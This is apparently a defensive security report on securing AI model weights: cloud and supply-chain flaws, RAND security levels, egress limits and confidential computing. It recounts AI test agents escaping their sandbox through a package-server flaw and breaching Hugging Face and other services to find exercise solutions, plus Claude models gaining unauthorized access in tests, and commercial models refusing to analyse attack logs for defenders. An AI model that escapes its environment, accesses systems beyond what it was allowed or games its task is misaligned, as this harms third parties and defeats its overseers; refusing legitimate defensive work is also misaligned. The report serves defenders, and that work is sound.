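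Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to NVIDIA's AI chips. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. While preparing a container, the toolkit ran a setup program with high privileges on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container. A customer could therefore run their own code on the host. On a shared machine, they could have read or altered other customers' data and models.

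Others agreed with Wiz about the flaw's severity, which matters because Wiz sells cloud security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming findings. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's own advisory, which lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as "total". CISA's assessment also lists no known exploitation, but it is dated July 18, 2025, only three days after NVIDIA published its bulletin, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later.

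The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. A developer that controls its hosts can check the version on each one in minutes, but on a managed service only the provider can check. Wiz advises first fixing the machines that run containers from untrusted or public sources, whether or not they are reachable from the internet. The attack arrives inside the container, so a firewall in front of the machine wouldn't stop it.

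A developer that rents whole machines doesn't share them with other customers, so it avoids the worst version of this problem, but it can still let an attack in by running someone else's container. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, because it had found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before and had used flaws of this kind to reach customer data at two other cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

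### Why one flaw reaches customers of many providers

Many cloud providers run the same underlying software. According to Wiz, the NVIDIA toolkit supports managed AI services at all the major providers. When the toolkit had a flaw, customers could not avoid it by switching providers, and a developer with copies of its weights in three clouds might have had the same vulnerability in all three.

The Atlantic Council brief of 2026 cites research showing that even cloud services developed independently, without shared code, can have similar flaws because they follow the same architectural patterns. It also warns that there is no systematic process for checking whether a flaw found at one provider is present at the others.

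A flaw in a component that many providers share is worth more to an attacker than one in a single provider's private software, which can be used only against that provider's customers. An attacker who finds a flaw in the layer between containers and AI chips, for example, can try it almost anywhere that runs AI, so a capable attacker can justify spending far more time looking for one. Shared components also help defenders, because one researcher's discovery and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Customers of managed services depend on their provider to do this.

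A defender tracing attack routes to the assets should mark components that appear in more than one cloud. Two barriers that rely on the same component count as one, because a single flaw in that component removes both.

### Compromised shared software

The NVIDIA flaw was unintentional, but attackers can also put malicious code into trusted software and wait for companies to install it.

In 2026, attackers put malicious code in packages from TanStack, a popular collection of open-source tools for building web applications, which developers download from the public registry npm. The attack was part of a wider campaign that security researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. According to Developments Today's summary of OpenAI's statement, *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, the code affected two employees' devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. The company said it found no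 evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, compromised its production systems or taken intellectual property.

The case matters mainly because the attackers needed to know so little about OpenAI. They changed a component that many companies use, and it entered OpenAI through normal software work, so they didn't have to trick a particular employee or find a gap in the company's network. Even two affected devices can matter, because an engineer's computer often holds source code and the keys to other systems. For this reason, this kind of weakness usually makes training methods easier for an intruder to reach than weights.

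OpenAI's finding that there was no evidence of theft is reassuring to the extent that its logs would have shown one. A terabyte of weights leaving the network should be easy to notice, but a few pages of notes on a training method would look like any other small upload, so logs that could rule out a theft of weights may miss a theft of notes.

A company needs a current list of every package on its machines, including the ones that other packages install automatically, so that staff can quickly search for affected versions when they learn of a compromise. They should then replace every key that an affected machine could read, even if nobody has seen the key used elsewhere.

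Following the advice to install patches quickly closes holes like the one in the NVIDIA toolkit, but it can also bring in malicious releases before anyone has spotted them. One compromise is to delay routine updates for a few days and let urgent security fixes through once a person has reviewed them. This works reasonably well unless the attacker has disguised the malicious release as an urgent fix.

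### Compromise of the provider itself

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 involved most of the weaknesses above. The attacker was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym (OpenAI, 2026). It turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk cyber activity to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an intermediary server running a third-party product called Artifactory. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

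The models inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the exercises. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reprints Hugging Face's summary of what followed. The models first took over a computing environment that belonged to a customer of another provider. From there they exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face's software loaded datasets. One let them read secrets stored on a processing machine, and the other let them run their own code on it. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took between July 9 and July 13.

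Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports from OpenAI's August review that the agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing machines, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the exercises. They also read some technical records about searches. The company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

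The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for something specific. Nothing in the account suggests that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped an attacker with the same access from reaching more valuable material. Hugging Face reported that the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An attacker who wanted customers' private models would have continued from there.

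OpenAI found that, along the route, its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Fortune (2026) names Modal Labs, a technology company, among those that the agents reached. None of these companies took part in the test, and Hugging Face's defenders could not have learned about the exposed accounts from a map of their own systems.

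Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, according to Avcioglu, six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The attack had started in OpenAI's own research environment, yet OpenAI found out later than the victim did. This is probably the most worrying detail for any developer that tests capable agents near its weights, because a path that lets an agent reach the internet may also let a file out. OpenAI's package server belongs on a map of these routes because it had a legitimate purpose and was one of the few permitted connections.

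When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company. Defenders who plan to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that their model will process attack records.

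Customers could see almost none of this. Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but only the company could tell whose data the agents had read. Similarly, in 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims among its customers. A customer can rely less on the provider's word by encrypting its data under a key that the provider doesn't hold, or by leaving a decoy credential in a private repository and watching for attempts to use it.

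### How much time a defender has

Some of these weaknesses need a patch, and the time available to apply it depends on how soon attackers start using the flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measured an average of 32 days between a patch and the first known exploitation for flaws exploited in 2021 and 2022. For 2023 the average was five days, so a 30-day deadline for patches was already out of date by then. Both figures describe attackers who had much weaker AI tools than attackers have now.

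The Atlantic Council brief reports that AI is speeding up both the discovery of flaws and the development of attacks, but it gives no new average in days. It cites a Google project in which an AI agent found and reproduced 20 flaws in popular open-source software without human help, and a collaboration between Mozilla and Anthropic that found 22 flaws in Firefox. Defenders ran both projects, but attackers with similar tools can also study a new patch to work out what it fixes.

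OpenAI's models used the Artifactory flaw before the vendor knew it existed, so defenders had no time to fix it first. They had a little more time with the NVIDIA flaw. NVIDIA learned of it on May 17, 2025, and published its bulletin 59 days later, on July 15. Wiz published a full technical explanation on July 17. A company that installed the fix a week after the bulletin would have been vulnerable for five days while the method was public.

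There are too many known flaws to treat each one as an emergency. According to the Atlantic Council brief, the US national vulnerability database had 339,010 entries in March 2026, while CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used had only 1,551, fewer than one in 200. CISA's catalogue is a good place to start, but it leaves out flaws without a CVE identifier, and cloud providers don't always request one for problems they fix themselves.

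The map of routes is a better guide to how urgent a fix is. Staff should fix a flaw within hours if the component stands between outsiders and the weights, even if nobody has reported an attack. The same flaw on an isolated test machine can wait for the regular update. Staff also need a way to act when they can't install a patch immediately. NVIDIA, for example, told customers how to switch off the vulnerable setup step until they could upgrade. A developer should know in advance which components it can turn off, how much work would stop, and who can authorize this on a weekend.

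## Restricting access to stored weights and limiting what can leave

A developer can close many of the routes to its weights at once by changing how it stores the weights and who can use them. The order of the steps matters, because a developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about, and a limit on outgoing data does little if a spare copy sits outside it. Most of the details in this section come from RAND's 2024 study, and a developer that wants a checklist can use the 262 controls that RAND later published for Security Level 3 (SL3).

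### Counting the copies and separating the keys

A developer first needs to find every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, compressed versions, backups and variants trained further for particular tasks. RAND warns that researchers may have copied weights to another server just to use them. At SL2, the developer must either prevent such copies technically or search its network for them regularly. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. This addresses the risk of a forgotten copy, which would make the protection around the main store pointless. However, researchers can no longer put a copy next to their experiment whenever they like.

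A developer that lost its only copy of the weights would have to pay for the training again, and RAND recommends backing up weights regularly in secure locations. One or two encrypted backups, listed in the same inventory as everything else, should be enough. Developers can delete most old checkpoints once a training run has succeeded, although researchers then lose the chance to study how the model developed.

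Encrypting the stored files prevents anyone without the key from reading them, such as a thief with a discarded disk or an outsider who finds a misconfigured storage folder. RAND asks for at least 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a dedicated system that checks who is requesting them. Encryption works best if different people run the storage and key systems, so that no administrator has both the files and the keys. If the cloud provider runs both systems, an intruder there may be able to get the files and the keys, so the developer should control the keys itself.

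Encryption adds almost no work for researchers day to day, but it doesn't stop an intruder who uses an account that is allowed to decrypt the weights. Every training or serving job needs such an account. The system that manages the decryption keys can also require further proof, such as attestation (a signed hardware report of which code is running), but the developer still has to reduce the number of accounts that can decrypt the weights.

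### Fewer people, and two for sensitive actions

In RAND's example limits for SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Everyone must renew their permissions from time to time.

Programs' access to the weights needs the same scrutiny as people's. A backup tool or monitoring program that can read every file is as useful to an intruder as a senior engineer's account. Its access is always available, and it has no human user who might notice something odd. Under RAND's SL3, no outside service has access to the weights.

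Letting fewer people and programs access the weights leaves an attacker fewer laptops to break into and fewer employees to bribe. But researchers then have to wait for permission, and some never get it. RAND points out that the number of people with access matters less if researchers can work through software that never shows them the weights file.

Requiring a second person's approval stops an intruder with one stolen account and an insider who acts alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets another person's authorization at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically.

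The same rule has to cover the code that protects the weights, or an intruder could change that code. RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change, and warns about ways around the rule, such as a "force submit" button for emergencies. It also recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each request for a full copy of the weights. At SL4, there is also a delay of, for example, 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect. Otherwise an attacker who controls two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

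Two-person approval slows urgent repairs and requires someone to be available at night. It also fails if the second person approves everything out of habit, so a developer should keep requests few enough for people to read them.

### Using the weights without being able to copy them

RAND's SL3 requires every copy of the weights to be protected by at least one of three access methods. These methods let researchers run the model, train it further or look inside it without being able to take the file away.

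The strictest way to limit access to stored weights is to allow it only through a small set of reviewed functions. Customers send text and get text back. For further training, researchers can use one function that returns the results of the model's last layer and another that passes error signals back through the model. Reviewing these functions is difficult because even one that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if a program calls it a trillion times. RAND also warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that scores the model by any formula the user supplies.

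The second way is to let approved researchers run any code they like but restrict how much data comes out. RAND suggests keeping each year's total output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights. One of its examples is a server that can send out 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year, which is 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model.

RAND's other example is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each of up to 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take out 1 TB, but someone who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB in a year, 60 times the suggested total. A developer that uses personal quotas therefore also needs a cap on their combined total.

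The third way is an isolated room. Engineers can do whatever they want with the weights on a network that has no outside connection, and guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves. This suits research that needs the most flexibility, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) needs full access to the weights, so it meets none of these three conditions. Researchers would have to rewrite the tools or use them in the isolated room. This is probably the largest burden SL3 places on a research team, and a developer can reduce it by keeping smaller, less sensitive models outside these restrictions for early experiments.

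### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. It is meant to slow theft when all the defences above have failed and an intruder can already read the file. Weights suit this defence because a large model takes time to send, unlike a stolen password, which an intruder can send instantly over almost any connection.

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 93 days.

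| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The full model compressed to 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The second row accounts for a thief compressing the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves all the times in the table, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. The third row reflects a warning about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each piece of text. RAND thinks even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the actual size.

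Limiting the connection speed only gives staff time to notice a theft. If nobody monitors the connection, a thief can still copy the whole model eventually. The amount stolen is the connection speed multiplied by the time until staff cut the connection. If that takes six hours, the thief gets 27 GB at 10 Mbit/s, but could have copied the whole model twice at 1 Gbit/s.

At SL4, RAND wants the limit to apply to every connection out of the protected environment. It wants hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, to enforce the limit because an intruder may be able to change a software setting. Its example is a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, an average of less than 13 kbit/s, and a 4-bit copy would take ten years to transfer. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialized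 service might.

The limit protects small models much less. An attacker could copy out a 10 GB model in 22 hours even at 1 Mbit/s. RAND expects that egress limits may stop being practical if the theft of much smaller models becomes dangerous.

A developer can also limit outgoing data to a list of permitted destinations. This blocks most direct transfers, but each permitted connection can become a way out. In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment could reach only a package server, and the models running in it escaped through a flaw in that server.

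RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Whether a limit is practical depends partly on the environment. A low limit is tolerable for a research store, which sends out code results, charts and short samples of text, but it is much harder to apply to a service with millions of users.

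### Why serving is the hard case

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a service sends 100 billion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 400 GB a day, or 37 Mbit/s on average. The 4-bit copy of the model is only as large as 30 hours of this traffic.

A cap on total volume therefore can't protect this service, because any cap low enough to stop a thief would also block customers. The service would use up RAND's example allowance for SL4, 50 GB a year, in three hours. The developer could divide the traffic among separate protected environments, each with its own allowance, but it would need about 2,900 of them, and an intruder who got into several could take a different piece of the model from each.

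A cap high enough to serve customers also leaves room for theft. An intruder who disguised stolen data as 1 percent of the traffic would take 4 GB a day and have a 4-bit copy of the weights in 125 days. Demand normally varies from day to day by much more than 1 percent, so a chart of total traffic wouldn't show the theft.

Limiting what can leave is easier when the weights are stored separately from the machines that serve the model. The store has no connection to the internet. It sends complete copies of the weights only to registered serving machines, and only after two people have approved the transfer. These transfers are huge and have to be fast, but they are rare, and staff know their timing and destination in advance. Everything else that leaves the store can therefore stay under a tight limit.

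The serving machines still need the full weights in memory, but they can connect only to the gateway, which accepts nothing except answers to customer requests. The gateway can compare the amount of data it passes on with the number of tokens it bills to each account. An intruder on a serving machine can no longer simply upload a file, and has to disguise the weights as answers to paying accounts. Separation also limits the loss, because a break-in on the serving side exposes the models in service but not the checkpoints or unreleased models.

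This arrangement causes researchers little inconvenience, since most of them don't work on the serving machines. Most of the inconvenience falls on operations staff, who need approval to add capacity and can't log in to a serving machine from wherever they are to fix a fault. A developer may want to approve a set number of extra copies in advance so that a sudden rise in demand doesn't force staff to bypass the rule.

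### Testing the result with outside attackers

A developer's own engineers tend to test the defences they thought of. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, the code and an employee's credentials. The team should pay special attention to the interface to the weights and the login system that protects it. SL4 adds regular manual and automated attempts to take the weights out.

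A useful test is to put a file of random data, as large as the real weights, in the store and have the team try to remove it. The developer can measure how many gigabytes left before someone stopped the transfer and compare that with the sizes in the table. The test should also include slow transfers over several weeks, because an alarm that catches a sudden rise in traffic may miss a small, steady flow.

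The developer should also check that closed connections are actually closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment before each test would be an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

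Outside testing requires money and staff time, and it gives a few outsiders detailed knowledge of the defences. Researchers may also lose access for a while if testing reveals a serious gap. Still, outside testing is the only step that shows whether the other steps work together.

### What developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems, as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It called the limits preliminary and experimental, and gave no speeds. It planned to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to copy the weights before staff noticed. In a shorter public account, Anthropic said its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests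 a theft.

To limit outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it detect and respond to other problems. Other developers could get this benefit even before they choose a limit.

The egress limits were among more than 100 new controls, which also included the two-person approval described above and a list of programs allowed to run on employees' devices. About 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic also wrote that it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which makes its account more believable.

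ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but it covers fewer insiders. SL3 covers insiders with legitimate access, while Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Two-person approval should make theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't claim to be highly protected against them. ASL-3 also doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically.

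*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* questions whether Anthropic meets even this standard. It argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand corporate spies inside those companies. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including approval before anyone deploys a model. This requirement would address the criticism if partners followed it, but outsiders can't tell from the report how well each one does.

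Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind ASL-3, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to go further than egress limits and keep weights on networks without any outside connection. But in May 2026 it reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years.

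By October 19, 2026, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security practices and was running real workloads in them to measure the productivity loss. It had given less attention to physical security. It had begun using some of the necessary controls routinely and planned to run models for inference (producing answers) in isolated environments soon. A broader effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering has a target date of July 1, 2027.

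Another prototype, built by Anthropic, runs on the company's live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to protect the integrity of the token stream, and Anthropic now also signs all its internal token traffic. A check like this could also help against theft, because stolen data disguised as answers wouldn't match what the model would have written. Anthropic has not published figures on how much hidden data the check would catch.

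In the older policies that Nevo compared, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for its most dangerous models and OpenAI committed to no concrete measures. SL2 requires encrypted storage on servers, logs of all sensitive access and regular searches for stray copies, but not narrow interfaces, small groups of authorized people or egress limits, which start at SL3 or SL4. OpenAI restricted outgoing connections in its July 2026 test environment, but the restriction failed.

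### Responding to a suspected copy

A developer will usually have to act before it knows whether anyone has taken the weights. The first signs may be an unexplained rise in traffic or an unrecognized login. RAND recommends having a qualified team on call around the clock at SL2 and above, because a theft at 1 Gbit/s could be finished overnight.

The team should cut the affected environment's outgoing connections and halt all transfers of weights from the store. It should disconnect the machines but leave them switched on, because switching them off destroys evidence in memory. Cutting off a research environment delays experiments, but cutting off the live service affects every customer, so the company should decide in advance who may do that without waiting for the chief executive.

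To preserve evidence, the team saves images of the affected machines and copies the access, key and network logs to a place the intruder can't reach. It should also ask the cloud provider to keep the provider's own logs, which may otherwise be deleted after a few weeks. RAND recommends storing records of sensitive access in a form that nobody can edit at SL2, and adding hardware protection for the logs at SL4.

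Egress limits also help investigators work out how much an intruder could have taken. If an intruder had access for ten days and the only way out was a connection limited to 1 Mbit/s, at most 108 GB could have left. That is just under a quarter of the 4-bit version of the model in the table, so the intruder could not have taken a full copy, even at 4 bits. Without a limit or reliable traffic records, the company may have to assume that the thief has everything.

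To revoke the intruder's access, the team ends all active sessions and replaces every password, token and key that the intruder could have read. It also re-encrypts the remaining copies of the weights under new keys, which protects those copies but usually not the stolen one. However, if the thief took only the encrypted file and the old key never left the key system, the developer can make the stolen file useless by destroying that key after re-encrypting its own copies.

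RAND advises companies to report severe breaches, confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement and others with a stake. The cloud provider needs to know at once because the intruder may have come through its systems, and so do other companies that host the same model. If the model could help someone build weapons, the government needs to know even before the company has confirmed the breach. Staff should find out in advance which laws and contracts set reporting deadlines, and the company should state in its first public statement what it has not yet ruled out.

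How much a company can repair after a breach depends on whether it still controls the machines that hold its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic contained the problem in 2026, within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had taken weights, so the models were still on systems Anthropic could control.

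Every copy of stolen weights is a complete working model, and anyone who has one can make more. A court can order a thief to delete the file but can't verify that no copy remains. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

After a theft, the developer can still limit some of the consequences. A thief can study the stolen model in private to find requests that get past its safety training, then try them on the live service. The developer should therefore strengthen the safeguards outside the model and watch for such attempts. It should also tell the people who defend against the model's most dangerous uses what the model can do, since they can no longer count on the developer to block those uses.

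## Protecting weights while a model is running

Encrypting the weights in storage and on the network doesn't protect them in the memory of the machines that answer requests, because an accelerator needs the weights' unencrypted values to multiply them by numbers from the prompt. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would remove this need, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it isn't yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI services.

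On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers) can read the memory of the programs running there. In a rented cloud, that includes the provider and anyone who has broken into the provider's systems. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, and the hardware signs a report of which program is running. The experts surveyed in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance.

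### From start-up to encrypted answer

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a reference design for serving a model inside a TEE. They assume the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, network and storage. The process has seven steps, and the developer has to trust someone at each step.

1. The hardware contains a secret signing key, the root of trust, on which all the later steps depend. The developer has to trust the hardware's maker and everyone who handled the machine before it reached the data center.
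2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the program that will run the model. Any change to the software changes its fingerprint. The developer has to trust the low-level code that takes these measurements.
3. The hardware signs a report with the fingerprints and a new public key that the TEE has just created. This is attestation. The developer has to trust that nobody has copied the signing key, because anyone who has it can sign false reports.
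4. The TEE sends the report to a key management service, which holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with an approved list, and sends back the key in a form that only this TEE can open. The developer has to trust whoever runs the service and everyone who can change its rules.
5. The host passes the encrypted weights to the TEE, where the program decrypts them. The host can't read them, but it can send the program malformed data, so the developer has to trust that the program has no bugs an attacker could exploit this way.
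6. The model runs. The weights are now readable inside the TEE and in the accelerator's memory, so the developer has to trust the makers of both chips.
7. The program encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE. If the customer has also encrypted the prompt for this particular TEE, the provider can read neither. In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the prompts at its own gateway, and only the weights stay hidden from it. In both versions, the developer has to trust the program to send out answers and nothing else.

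An attestation report identifies the program but can't show that it is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the developer and the provider to be able to read the program's source code. Each can then build the program separately and check that the results are identical, which would reveal anything someone had added to one of the builds. The finished program isn't secret, so it mustn't contain any of the developer's secrets. It should also contain as little outside software as possible, because a flaw in that software could expose the weights. This is difficult because running a model usually requires large libraries such as PyTorch.

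### Who controls the key

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's key management service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rule that reserves the key for the TEE, then decrypt the stored weights without attacking the TEE. The provider could also bypass the rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that keeping the key there breaks the assurance that the provider can't access the weights.

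A developer can run the service on its own machine instead, perhaps in another cloud. The provider then can't edit the rules, but the developer has to build a secure key store, protect its connection to the TEE, and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. If the software accepts an invalid signature, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one.

Under RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, the key service effectively has to run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes this hard. The service could run continuously and keep the key in protected memory, but a power failure could then wipe the key. The developer would therefore need a tested way to recover.

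For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. They also recommend logging each use of the key. The developer also has to remove old programs from the approved list. Otherwise, an intruder can deliberately start a version with a known flaw, and it will pass attestation.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) does not protect copies of the weights outside it. Training normally leaves unencrypted copies of the finished weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying these once the encrypted version is ready, or running the training inside a TEE too. Encrypted copies also need protection, because a thief can keep one for years in the hope of getting the key or breaking the encryption.

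### Including the accelerator

TEEs first appeared in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server's operating system. Large models run on accelerators, which are separate chips, so the protection has to extend to them. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Design | How the weights reach the chip that uses them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CPU only | They stay inside the CPU's TEE | CPUs are too slow to serve the largest models to many customers |
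| CPU TEE with an ordinary accelerator attached | The CPU's TEE decrypts them and sends them unencrypted to an accelerator that only it may use | Someone may be able to read them on the connection |
| TEEs on both chips | The CPU's TEE decrypts them, then encrypts them again for the accelerator | They are readable on both chips, so a flaw in either TEE can expose them |
| Accelerator-controlled | The CPU forwards encrypted weights that only the accelerator can decrypt | Still largely a research design |

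*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) estimates that TEEs add roughly 10 to 20 percent delay, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, one of them on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. If each machine handles correspondingly fewer requests, a service that uses 10,000 accelerators would need another 1,000 to 2,000. Some hardware researchers say the H100's protected mode is about as fast as its ordinary mode, so the delay probably depends on the workload. These estimates are for TEEs already on sale, so a developer can't use them to predict the slowdown from an accelerator-controlled design.

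The H100 and its successor, Blackwell, have their own TEEs. Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell still relies on a CPU TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's TEE may defeat the accelerator's protection as well. They also found that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products should withstand.

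Even with confidential computing on, the weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's system controls which software may read this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, because the chip reads the weights so often that decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who could read the memory hardware directly would get the unencrypted weights.

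A large model runs on many accelerators at once. The largest group that NVIDIA's confidential computing covers is one full rack of its Vera Rubin system. It doesn't encrypt traffic between racks, so the developer has to do that separately. A single machine without confidential computing breaks the guarantee for the whole cluster.

### What outsiders can check

Developers that use several kinds of chip have to repeat this analysis for each one. elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with a different security design. The post also says that Google's chips, called TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing. However, Google has announced a private AI service that runs on TPUs. A developer that plans to put weights on TPUs should ask Google which attacks its protection covers.

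Outside experts have trouble checking these systems. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on scattered public information to reconstruct NVIDIA's design. Only one component was open source, and the researchers had to make educated guesses about the parts they couldn't test. They reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA. There is also no standard criterion for building a TEE on an accelerator, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), so a developer can't simply compare two chips' scores.

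The SL5 draft calls for accelerators with much stronger protections than current chips provide. They should be able to block the host from their memory without help from the CPU, encrypt their links to other accelerators, and run only signed code. They should also detect tampering, and might respond by erasing their secrets.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that signed code alone may not be enough, because an attacker could combine individually harmless approved operations to get data out. They see two promising solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator check the order of tasks. The other is to allow only a few larger programs that experts have verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could take the second approach without a chip maker's help, but its software might become more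 complicated.

### Attacks that need physical access

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three exploit the connection between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

Intel (2025) describes Battering RAM and WireTap as specific to its third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory called DDR4. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used less than $1,000 of hardware and took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that let them forge attestation reports that Intel's own verification software accepted. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines.

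In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report extending this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that also cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. They needed both physical access and control of the machine's operating system. On Intel machines with every security update installed, they extracted the secret key behind attestation. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar software-based attacks.

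The most important result for AI developers is that Chuang and colleagues could pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any TEE protection. They combined a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, so they didn't have to break into the accelerator. This defeats the attestation that key release depends on in the seven steps above. A developer's key service that accepted these reports would send the key to a machine where the thief could read everything. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on a programming tool and the front end of a language model service, not on a frontier developer's system.

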